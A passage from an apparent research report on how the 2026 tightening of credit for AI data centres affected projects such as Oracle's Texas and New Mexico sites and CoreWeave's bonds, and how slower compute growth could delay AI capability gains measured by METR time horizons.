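|---|---|---|
| Private debt funds without withdrawals | Can lend what investors have committed | Can still lend, but mainly to the safest projects |
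| Private credit funds with withdrawals | Depends on new investors | Probably very little |
| Life insurers | Strong, within capital rules | Only with a very strong tenant or guarantor |
| Securitisation | Limited, for finished sites | Weak, at higher yields |
| Sovereign wealth funds | Strong, in exchange for shares | Weaker, though their other income helps |
| Governments | Slow | Possible, if voters accept it |
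| Chip makers | Strong | Weak |
| Hyperscalers | Strong | Able to pay, but less willing |

Several of these sources draw on the same institutions for money. Insurers invest in private credit funds, buy securitised bonds and hold the debt of chip SPVs, so a change in their capital rules would affect all three. Banks lend to private credit funds and also make the construction loans that securitisation is supposed to repay. If Google supports a building's rent, the debt still depends on Google after it moves from a bank to an insurer.

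The greatest shared risk is that hyperscalers cut their spending. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS warns that contractors, chip makers, AI developers and private lenders would then all lose revenue at once. The BIS also warns that companies may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender, which would make the collateral worth less than each lender assumed.

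## The tightening of 2026 and which projects it affected

Lenders grew more cautious about AI projects during 2026. The year began with trouble at private credit funds, which had more to do with software companies than with data centres. By October, banks and bond investors were turning down AI deals or demanding much higher yields, although the strongest borrowers could still raise tens of billions of dollars in a week.

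### January to June: nervous funds, easy credit

At the end of January, Anthropic released plugins for its Claude models that seemed able to automate legal work and other office jobs. Investors sold shares in software companies, then began to worry about the private credit funds that had lent to such companies, and some asked the funds for their money back. Axios' *Private credit woes could become data center difficulties* reported in March that the record flow of new money into these funds appeared to have slowed, which could leave them less to lend to data centres.

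AI borrowers still had little trouble that spring. In the last week of March, as conflict in the Middle East raised fears of inflation, investors took more than $5 billion out of American investment-grade debt, the largest weekly outflow in almost a year. But Oracle, Alphabet and Amazon sold more than $80 billion of dollar debt in the first quarter, according to Bloomberg's *AI Juggernaut Rumbles on Even as Markets Whipsaw* (2026). CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of high-yield bonds soon afterwards.

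Lenders were already selling some of this debt, as they usually do with large loans. A group of banks was selling $3 billion of loans for a Meta-backed data centre in Ohio, and PIMCO planned to sell part of its $14 billion of debt for an Oracle site in Michigan.

### Government yields and the central banks

Government bond yields rose mainly because of higher energy prices, which the Bank of England attributes to the conflict in the Middle East, and worries about public debt. In September the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate for the first time since 2023. On October 14 a high inflation figure briefly pushed the ten-year US government yield above 5.30%, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026).

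AI borrowing may have added to the rise in Treasury yields. According to *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (董, 2026), Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, said around the end of September that heavy bond sales by technology companies were crowding out other borrowers and were one reason for higher yields. An insurer that spends more of its money on Amazon's bonds has less for government debt, so the government has to offer a higher yield to attract other buyers. If Warsh is right, each hyperscaler bond sale slightly raises borrowing costs for every developer, including those with no connection to a hyperscaler.

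The Bank of England is more tentative. It thinks AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) around the world, but it attributes the rise in British yields mainly to expected policy rates.

Higher yields especially hurt owners of finished data centres, because long leases fix their rent. At the start of 2026, the top-rated bonds backed by such rent yielded less than 5%. By October they yielded nearly 7%, according to Carolyn Campbell, a Morgan Stanley strategist quoted in 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). On a loan repaid over 20 years, an increase from 5% to 7% cuts the debt that the same rent can support by about 15%. Campbell expects these bonds to become much harder to sell as the borrowing cost approaches 8%.

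### June to September: issuance falls by 80%

Global issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. Monthly totals vary a lot, and one deal can distort them. Anthropic's June chip deal came to $34.5 billion. Even if the June total includes that deal, the rest was more than three times September's total, and September is usually a busy month for bond sales.

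Investors' caution probably explains more of the fall in issuance than a lack of projects does. If borrowers had simply needed less money, lenders would have competed for the remaining deals, and yields would probably have fallen relative to those on other debt. Instead, AI borrowers had to offer higher yields.

The tightening was clearest in the high-yield market. Between July and early October, developers sold four high-yield data-centre bonds, all below face value. Only three of the ten sold in the previous 12 months had been priced below face value. In mid-August Zenith Arc, a developer backed by Fluidstack and a Coatue business, sold bonds at 99.5 cents on the dollar for a site that the trading firm Jane Street will rent.

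CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors more. It sold $2.3 billion of bonds with a 7.875% coupon at 98.5 cents on the dollar, so it received about $35 million less than it must repay. It also agreed to repay part of the principal in instalments, which leaves less to refinance at the end. A tenant as strong as Meta would previously have reassured investors, but 董 reports that they now also wanted to be paid for the risk of construction problems.

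The caution was specific to AI. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that buyers in the investment-grade market in September were wary of AI companies' bonds but bid keenly for those of banks and industrial companies.

### Oracle's $38 billion in Texas and Wisconsin

JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG led $38 billion of construction loans for data centres that Oracle will rent in Texas and Wisconsin. At Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except IT hardware, the loans would pay for about 2.7 gigawatts.

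The banks intended to sell much of this debt to other investors. By mid-October they had been unable to sell it for more than six months, and lenders were offering some of it at a discount, according to SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026). That page contains AI-written summaries of a news article, so its details are less reliable than those of the New Mexico case.

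Oracle's creditworthiness is the most likely reason for the weak demand. S&P had cut its rating to one step above high yield in July, and Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing capacity from it. In a presentation that month, OpenAI forecast that between 2026 and 2030 it would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in, while its annual revenue grew from $36 billion to $350 billion. An investor who buys one of these construction loans is therefore relying indirectly on that growth.

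Work in Texas and Wisconsin can continue because the banks have already committed the money, but those banks have less room to lend to other projects. By early October, MUFG, its Japanese rival SMBC, and Société Générale had become choosier about data-centre loans. SMBC had helped lead Oracle's New Mexico loan, and Société Générale had led $7.1 billion of debt for the first Stargate site. All three had lent heavily to Oracle's projects, so they may simply have reached their limits.

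### Oracle's $18 billion in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a 2.45-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, according to Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning*. Stack Infrastructure, which belongs to Blue Owl, is developing it, and Oracle will be the tenant. The trouble there began with power and permits:

1. In late 2025, about 20 banks lent some $18 billion for the project, and Blue Owl supplied about $3 billion of equity.
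2. Local residents had opposed the project since at least 2025. In summer 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans, as Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, reports. By mid-August the gas pipeline for the site had met two refusals, and Oracle was looking for another route.
3. On September 18, Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the loan at 89–91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*. Attempts to sell it more widely had stalled, so banks held more of it than they had planned.
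4. On September 24, news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, citing possible delays in securing power. Force majeure is an event outside a company's control that can excuse it from a contractual duty.

Oracle's force majeure notice was less drastic than it sounded. A source told Reuters, for *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the cost of the debt. Oracle pays Blue Owl rent equal to a 9% return on Blue Owl's equity during development and about 11% after completion. The notice lets Oracle pay the lower rent for longer, a difference of about $60 million for each year of delay on $3 billion of equity. Blue Owl would still receive the higher rent for the full period, starting later.

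So the lenders should still be paid, and people who know the loan told The Information that it was well structured. But a price of 90 cents means buyers wanted a much higher return. Assuming the loan had four years left and Oracle paid everything it owed, someone who bought at that price would earn about three percentage points a year more than the loan's interest rate. That premium may reflect doubts about Oracle's credit, a shortage of investors with room for more Oracle debt, or both. The force majeure notice can't explain it, since the price had fallen at least six days before the news.

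The notice affected other debt. Oracle's bonds due in 2055 fell to 77 cents on the dollar, and spreads on bonds for other data centres that Oracle will rent jumped, then partly recovered the same day. A banker expected some lenders to ask for stricter protection in new contracts. Ehsan (2026), in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*, reports that in early November a seller was offering about a dozen data-centre loans worth roughly $500 million, including part of the New Mexico loan.

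Oracle maintains that the project is on schedule to open in 2028. If it opens late, the cause will probably be the power supply, because the construction money was in place before credit tightened.

### CoreWeave's bonds in October

On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%, and over five trading days they lost more than a quarter of their value. The $2.75 billion of bonds it had sold in April with a 9.75% coupon were trading at 81 cents on the dollar, a yield of more than 15%, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reported that the yield on another CoreWeave bond briefly passed 16% in the week of October 14.

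At 15% instead of 9.75%, CoreWeave would pay an extra $52.5 million a year on each new $1 billion it borrowed.

Default insurance gives a rough idea of how worried investors were. The yearly chance of default that a premium implies is approximately:

default probability = premium ÷ (1 − share recovered after default)

Insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 5.47% a year at the end of June and 8.81% on October 12. If investors expected to recover 40% after a default (a common assumption), the implied chance of default rose from about 9% to 15% a year, or from about 38% to 55% over five years. The New York Times put the figure above 60%, according to *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). These estimates probably overstate the risk, because sellers of the insurance also charge extra for taking on the chance of a large loss.

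Phillips and Peck found no single cause for the sell-off, though the inflation figure that day probably contributed. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told staff that markets sometimes act irrationally when they misunderstand a new kind of technology company. The shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended CoreWeave. But in November CoreWeave still ruled out new unsecured borrowing at such yields.

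### Listings and other deals that changed

Nebius, another neocloud, considered a high-yield bond in September but dropped the idea in October, according to Reuters. It instead borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup, secured on its assets, to develop data centres and buy chips. At Epoch AI's price for finished capacity, the loan would pay for about 80 megawatts. Nebius plans five gigawatts, at a cost of about $250 billion, and has raised perhaps a fifth of that.

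Firmus, an Australian AI cloud company backed by Nvidia, shelved a listing that it hoped would value it at more than $30 billion. SB Energy, which is developing sites for OpenAI, put on hold a listing planned at a valuation of $50 billion. SB Energy needs $174 billion to deliver on its contracts and has yet to complete a data centre, so it depends much more on outside money than a company that already earns rent.

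Volta, also a neocloud, did get its $5 billion loan, but JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer investors a larger discount and more interest, which raised the yield above 11%. At least 18 data-centre financings were trading at double-digit yields by late October, according to 金融界. The article draws on interviews with more than 30 bankers, fund managers and others involved in recent deals, who all said that raising money had become clearly harder than a few months earlier.

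Some lenders rejected deals because of particular terms or locations. One hedge fund refused a deal because the other party could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late. The investment firm KKR was avoiding remote data centres because they might be hard to reuse when the lease ends. Carlyle had passed on several deals to keep its portfolio diversified. A large European bank was close to its lending limit and needed up to five months to sell debt or transfer its risk before it could lend again.

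### How widely credit had tightened

The figures below come from 金融界, MarketWatch and Reuters. They cover different periods.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield on investment-grade technology bonds | about 4.6%, October 2025 | about 6%, October 2026 |
| Spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds | start of 2026 | about 0.5 points wider, early November |
| Spread on bonds of comparable industrial companies | start of 2026 | about 0.2 points wider, early November |
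| Spread on high-yield bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale | 9.04 points, early May | 12.67 points, October 13 |

The average yield on technology bonds rose by about 1.4 percentage points over a year. Wider spreads probably explain no more than half a point of that, and higher government yields the rest.

For the riskiest borrowers, the spread was the larger problem. The average spread across all high-yield bonds was 3.16 points in mid-October, about a quarter of the CCC spread. S&P rated CoreWeave in the B range, above CCC, but its bonds traded more like CCC debt.

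### Large sales in late October and November

The strongest companies kept borrowing throughout this period, but investors demanded more in return. In the last week of October, technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars, and banks and Blackstone announced the $63 billion deal for Anthropic's chips. Default insurance on SpaceX, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle had reached record prices the week before.

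On November 5, two days after US elections in which the Democrats won control of Congress, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion in market value. Investors expected closer oversight of data centres. Within days, some banks that had recently competed to fund AI projects told Reuters' sources that they were reluctant to finance more, even with support from Google or Anthropic. Bonds that Meta and SpaceX had sold were trading below face value.

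Despite this, Anthropic completed its record listing two weeks later, and at the end of November Brill saw no damage to the wider investment-grade market. Brill adds that credit investors now prefer finished projects to ones under construction, and want faster repayment and stronger leases. Invesco was holding back some cash because it expected yields on AI debt to rise further. If many funds do the same, new bonds will be harder to sell for a while, but the funds will still have money to lend once yields are high enough.

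The Bank of England likewise judged in November that stress had spread little between markets. It worried more about the growing links between AI borrowers and their lenders, which make stress more likely to spread. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve compared the AI build-out with the broadband investment boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

### Early December: more money from shares

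On December 2, Amazon announced a $13 billion sale of convertible bonds. According to 金融界's *AI投资热潮掀起史无前例融资潮！* (2026), it was the largest ever sale of bonds that investors can choose, but are not required, to convert into shares. EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to use the money for general purposes, including AI infrastructure and paying down debt.

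Eight other technology companies, including Meta and Oracle, had also announced plans in 2026 to raise up to $486 billion from shares and share-linked securities. The total includes unfinished programmes, so they may never raise all of it. Across the American market, companies had raised almost $695 billion this way by early December, more than the previous record of about $629 billion in 2021, according to InternetUA's *Технологічні гіганти оголосили про залучення рекордних $486 млрд* (2026).

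This could be a sign that bond investors are unwilling to buy much more of these companies' debt. It could also reflect Amazon's share price, which had risen about 14% since the start of the year, because a company has good reason to sell shares or convertible bonds when its share price is high. Both probably played a part. A large company with a valuable stock had this alternative, which CleanSpark and Nebius largely lacked.

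### What happened to the affected projects

The table sorts the main cases by outcome. A dash means that the reports on the case give no figure or name.

| Outcome | Case | Capacity | AI developer or user | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer | CleanSpark's $2.3 billion bond | – | Meta | Investors' caution about construction |
| Dearer | Volta's $5 billion loan | – | – | Caution about neoclouds |
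| Dearer, mainly for the banks | Oracle's $38 billion loans in Texas and Wisconsin | – | Probably OpenAI | Few buyers for more Oracle debt |
| Restructured | Nebius, from a bond to a bank loan | 5 GW planned in total | Several customers | Weak bond market |
| Restructured | CoreWeave, from unsecured bonds to customer payments and secured loans | Many sites | OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, among others | Yields of about 15% |
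| Delayed | Firmus's listing | – | – | Weak demand for shares |
| Delayed | SB Energy's listing | 4.25 GW under Nvidia's guarantee | OpenAI | Weak demand for shares |
| At risk of delay | Project Jupiter | 2.45 GW | OpenAI | Power, permits and local opposition |
| Cancelled | Microsoft's reported role as main tenant of Nscale's site in Loughton, England | – | Microsoft | No grid power expected until the 2030s |

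Tighter credit was clearly the cause where financing became more expensive or was restructured. The effect of the delayed listings is less clear, because a company can sometimes replace the money from a share sale with a loan or a customer's prepayment, and neither Firmus nor SB Energy is known to have stopped building. Nscale says its relationship with Microsoft hasn't changed, and it is looking at other power sources and sites.

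OpenAI appears most often among the affected projects, mainly because of its contracts with Oracle and SB Energy. Anthropic is similarly exposed through Nscale, another company that plans to list its shares. Anthropic can cancel a $45 billion contract with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia runs late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000, so a lender has to consider the chance that the project will lose its customer because of a construction delay.

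### Power, permits and local opposition

Physical and political obstacles stopped or slowed many more projects. By mid-October, the data firm RegLayer had counted at least 47 large data-centre projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked, according to Parekh's summary of Financial Times reporting. More than 1,000 American communities had tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year, and some utility regulators were refusing grid connections to projects without their own power supply. RegLayer's figure covers everything from short delays to permanent refusals and isn't broken down by cause, so it doesn't show how many of the 47 projects also had trouble borrowing.

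These causes are also hard to separate. Lenders avoid sites without power or permits, so a developer may blame the credit market for a refusal that any sensible lender would also have made when credit was easy. In New Mexico, a stalled pipeline itself affected credit by influencing the terms that banks wanted on unrelated loans.

### Did any large project die for lack of credit?

By early December 2026, the tightening had probably not caused any developer to cancel a data centre for lack of a lender, at least among projects large enough to attract national reporting. In early October, 董 reported that no major deal had been withdrawn and that banks had not abandoned any loan sale because of weak pricing. Nebius dropped its bond later that month but found another lender. The reports from November and early December describe reluctant banks, wider spreads and shelved bond offerings, but do not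 mention any large data centre cancelled because its developer could not borrow.

Cancellations of this kind are easy to miss, though, because a developer that can't find a lender has little reason to announce it. The deals that KKR and Carlyle turned down have not been identified. Most of the sites under construction in November had arranged their loans while credit was easier. If banks stay as reluctant as they were that month, the first projects to suffer will be those that planned to borrow in late 2026 or 2027, many of which have not broken ground.

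## From delayed financing to delayed training compute

If a bank refuses a loan in December 2026, developers lose computing capacity that would have opened one to three years later, but the models they are training that month are unaffected. In the meantime, installed chips keep running and builders finish the sites that are already financed.

### When the missing capacity would have opened

The wait depends on what the money was for. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long AI projects at different scales of investment take to go from first plan to working result. The last column of the table adds these lead times to December 2026.

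| What the money pays for | Developer's total investment in compute | Lead time | When a refusal in December 2026 would be felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | At once |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year | Mid-2027 |
| A data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
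| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years | End of 2030 to end of 2031 |

Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion to take four to five years. Developers build the largest sites in phases, so part of a campus can open well before the rest.

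Lenders have already committed much of the money for 2027. The lenders behind Anthropic's June chip deal should have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027, and CoreWeave can draw on its March loan until June of that year. Even a severe tightening of credit would therefore have little effect on the capacity that opens in the first half of 2027. Figures for installed capacity could look healthy for a year or more after lenders stopped making new loans.

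### Flat spending still adds capacity

A simple equation shows what happens when spending stops growing:

K(t+1) = (1 − d)·K(t) + p·I

K is a developer's computing capacity at the start of a year, d is the share of that capacity lost during the year as chips fail or are retired, I is the developer's spending on new chips that year, and p is the capacity each dollar buys. Capacity grows when p·I exceeds d·K. The yearly growth rate is p·I/K − d, which falls as K rises because the same purchase adds proportionally less to a larger stock.

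Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of computing capacity, loses a fifth of its capacity each year and buys 170 units in the first year. In the second column of the table, its purchases then grow 2.5× a year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity worldwide have grown at this rate since 2024. In the other two columns, spending stays at the first year's level.

| End of year | Purchases grow 2.5× a year | Flat spending, chips improve by 49% a year | Flat spending, chips do not improve |
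|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 625 | 453 (+81%) | 370 (+48%) |
| 3 | 1,563 | 740 (+63%) | 466 (+26%) |
| 4 | 3,906 | 1,154 (+56%) | 543 (+16%) |

Because chips improve each year, capacity still more than quadruples between the first year and the fourth if spending stays flat. But the developer ends with less than a third of the capacity it would have had on the old path. In the last column, spending in the second year would have to fall by more than 70% for capacity to shrink. A credit squeeze is therefore much more likely to slow the growth of compute than to reverse it.

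The equation leaves out the lag between financing and spending. Spending in any year mostly follows from contracts that the developer and its lenders signed earlier, so a lender's refusal today lowers I only in a later year.

### Why larger steps take longer

Epoch AI also expects investors to fund increases in compute in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and to see what each step earns before they fund the next. They could in principle pay for a thousandfold increase at once, but the losses would be ruinous if they had overestimated the returns. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors also wait longer to see what they earn. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold rise in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

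Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then probably had more than $15 billion of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so the lead time lengthens by less than two years. The total delay is longer because Epoch AI adds up the waits from successive steps.

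The one-year rule is based on six rough estimates for very different kinds of project, from a cloud rental to a chip factory. Epoch AI itself thinks the increase could plausibly be as small as four months. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors might learn to judge returns without waiting for a finished product.

There was also no sign of a slowdown by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about 3× a year, faster than the 2.2× in the analysis. But developers arranged most of that capacity while credit was easy.

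Cautious lenders can lengthen the time between a developer's sites even if builders work as fast as before. Suppose each site is twice as large as the last and takes two years to build. If lenders will fund the next site when the current one is half finished, the size of new sites doubles every year. If lenders first want a finished building and a year of rent, it doubles every three years, or grows by 26% a year. Brill observes that credit investors now prefer finished projects, which suggests a move in that direction, though a much less extreme one.

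### Protecting the largest training run

A developer whose total compute grows more slowly can keep enlarging its biggest training run by giving that run a larger share of the total. Epoch AI thought in October 2025 that doing this could sustain fivefold yearly growth in developers' training compute for another one to two years.

That estimate is easy to check roughly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training takes about a tenth of a developer's research and development (R&D) compute and experiments take the rest. If total R&D compute grows by a factor of g each year and training compute grows fivefold, training's share grows by a factor of 5/g each year. The table shows how long that share takes to rise from 10% to 50%, a limit chosen for illustration.

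| Yearly growth in total R&D compute | Time until training takes half |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.3 years |
| 2.2× | 2.0 years |
| 1.5× | 1.3 years |
| None | 1.0 year |

Tighter credit thus uses up the margin faster. The one to two years also began in October 2025, so some of the margin should already be gone, based on Epoch AI's original figures. Faster growth since then has probably preserved part of it, but outsiders can't tell how much because developers rarely publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report this.

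Taking chips from customers would be expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went to serving customers. So less than $3 billion of compute supported $16.28 billion of revenue. Each dollar of compute that Anthropic moved from customers to training could cost it more than $5 in sales, and lenders look to those sales when deciding whether to finance the next site. Cutting experiments costs less, at least until the lack of new ideas begins to show.

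A developer can also serve customers with fewer chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work, and a developer with unchanged demand could have freed more than two fifths of the chips involved. But demand has grown, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet it, so customers probably absorb most of the gain.

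A developer could also rent compute from someone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which left plenty for them to bid for. But renting can be expensive. In Anthropic's third quarter, compute and infrastructure costs rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, and expensive short-term contracts made up about half of those costs, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic, with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, can pay that for a while, but a developer that depends on its next funding round might not be able to.

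Large training runs also need fast connections between chips, so capacity scattered over many small sites is better suited to serving customers or running experiments.

### How late the next tenfold step would be

Once a developer has no more compute to reallocate to training, its training compute can grow only as fast as its total compute. A tenfold increase then takes log(10)/log(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor. If compute grows fivefold a year, this takes about 17 months. If the logarithmic growth rate is half that, compute grows by a factor of √5 (about 2.2) a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 34 months.

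The first tenfold step would then come 17 months late, the second 34 months late, and each later step would add another 17 months. A single delayed site is much less serious. If a campus opens a year late and everything after it stays on schedule, the developer loses only that year, or less if it can rent capacity in the meantime. The effect on training compute therefore depends most on whether tighter credit lowers the growth rate for years or only interrupts growth.

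### From compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

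The model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute. The function F converts this effective compute into a horizon. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when a developer has more compute for experiments, E. The parameters λ and β are both positive. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

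The main result takes four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β.
2. That rate can be steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. The logarithm of A then grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E.
3. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. F must therefore be a power law over that range, so that Y is proportional to (A·C)^γ for some constant γ.
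4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total R&D compute, the logarithm of the horizon grows γ(1 + λ/β) times as fast as the logarithm of that total.

Capability growth is then proportional to compute growth. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. Ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would lengthen the tasks a model can do by a factor of about 2.8. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments would eventually lengthen them by a factor of about 7.7, because better algorithms would add to the effect.

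By these numbers, raising training's share of compute from 10% to 50% multiplies training compute by five and lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 2.1, or roughly one doubling. That equals seven months of progress on the 2019–2025 trend, and a developer can make this shift only once. It would also cut experiments from 90% of compute to 50%, which would slow algorithmic progress and in time reduce the factor of 2.1 to about 1.6, or about five months of progress.

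### Testing the first equation

Whitfill and colleagues tested step three on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. If F is a power law, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for each family.

They had 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured those of the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because the largest models had too little training data for their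 size. Correcting for that raised R² to 0.949.

This is decent support for the first equation, but from only two families. It does not test the second equation, because algorithms barely change within a family. The historical trend is also inconclusive, because research staff, compute and revenue all grew together.

### The projected delays

The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's projections of compute spending to 2030, then assumes that growth stays at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute growth slows from about 2028 on this path. The table compares the resulting dates with those implied by a continuation of the old trend.

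| Milestone | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because a developer would not yet have reached them when the slowdown begins. The last row replaces the straight line in the test with a curve, which fits the data slightly better. With this change, the delay grows from two years to seven, so the forecast is very sensitive to the shape of a curve that 30 data points can hardly determine.

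### The forecast a year later

Measured horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected about 24 hours by the end of the year. The twelve-hour estimate had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

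METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

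The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was therefore easier to achieve, which is a problem for a model that projects the old ratio between horizon and compute into the future.

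Faster compute growth accounts for some of the acceleration. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4× a year, and better chips raise the growth in compute itself to perhaps 6×. The paper's estimates imply that this would make horizons about 4.9 times as long each year, whereas a four-month doubling makes them eight times as long. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that something other than total compute helped. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, points to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The post predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of compute, which would make it another one-time gain from reallocation.

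OpenAI's spending plan has changed too. The paper's projections came from a September 2025 article in The Information with a headline figure of $350 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. If the $600 billion covers 2026 to 2030 and starts from $50 billion, spending needs to grow only about 45% a year. With chips that improve by 49% a year, compute would grow about 2.2× a year, compared with roughly 4.5× at OpenAI's recent pace.

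On a log scale, that is almost exactly half. So the larger plan still includes the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues assumed, and it starts sooner. But OpenAI's plans change quickly. Three months before the $600 billion figure, Altman had spoken of $1.4 trillion over eight years.

### Can AI research labour replace compute?

The second equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, and they accept that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In an appendix they add human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

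AI systems now do a good deal of research work, so the effective supply of labour can grow much faster than 1.6× a year. Campbell (2026) reported in September that, by Anthropic's own figure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important outside evidence, although Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Its estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when it includes other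 developers' models.

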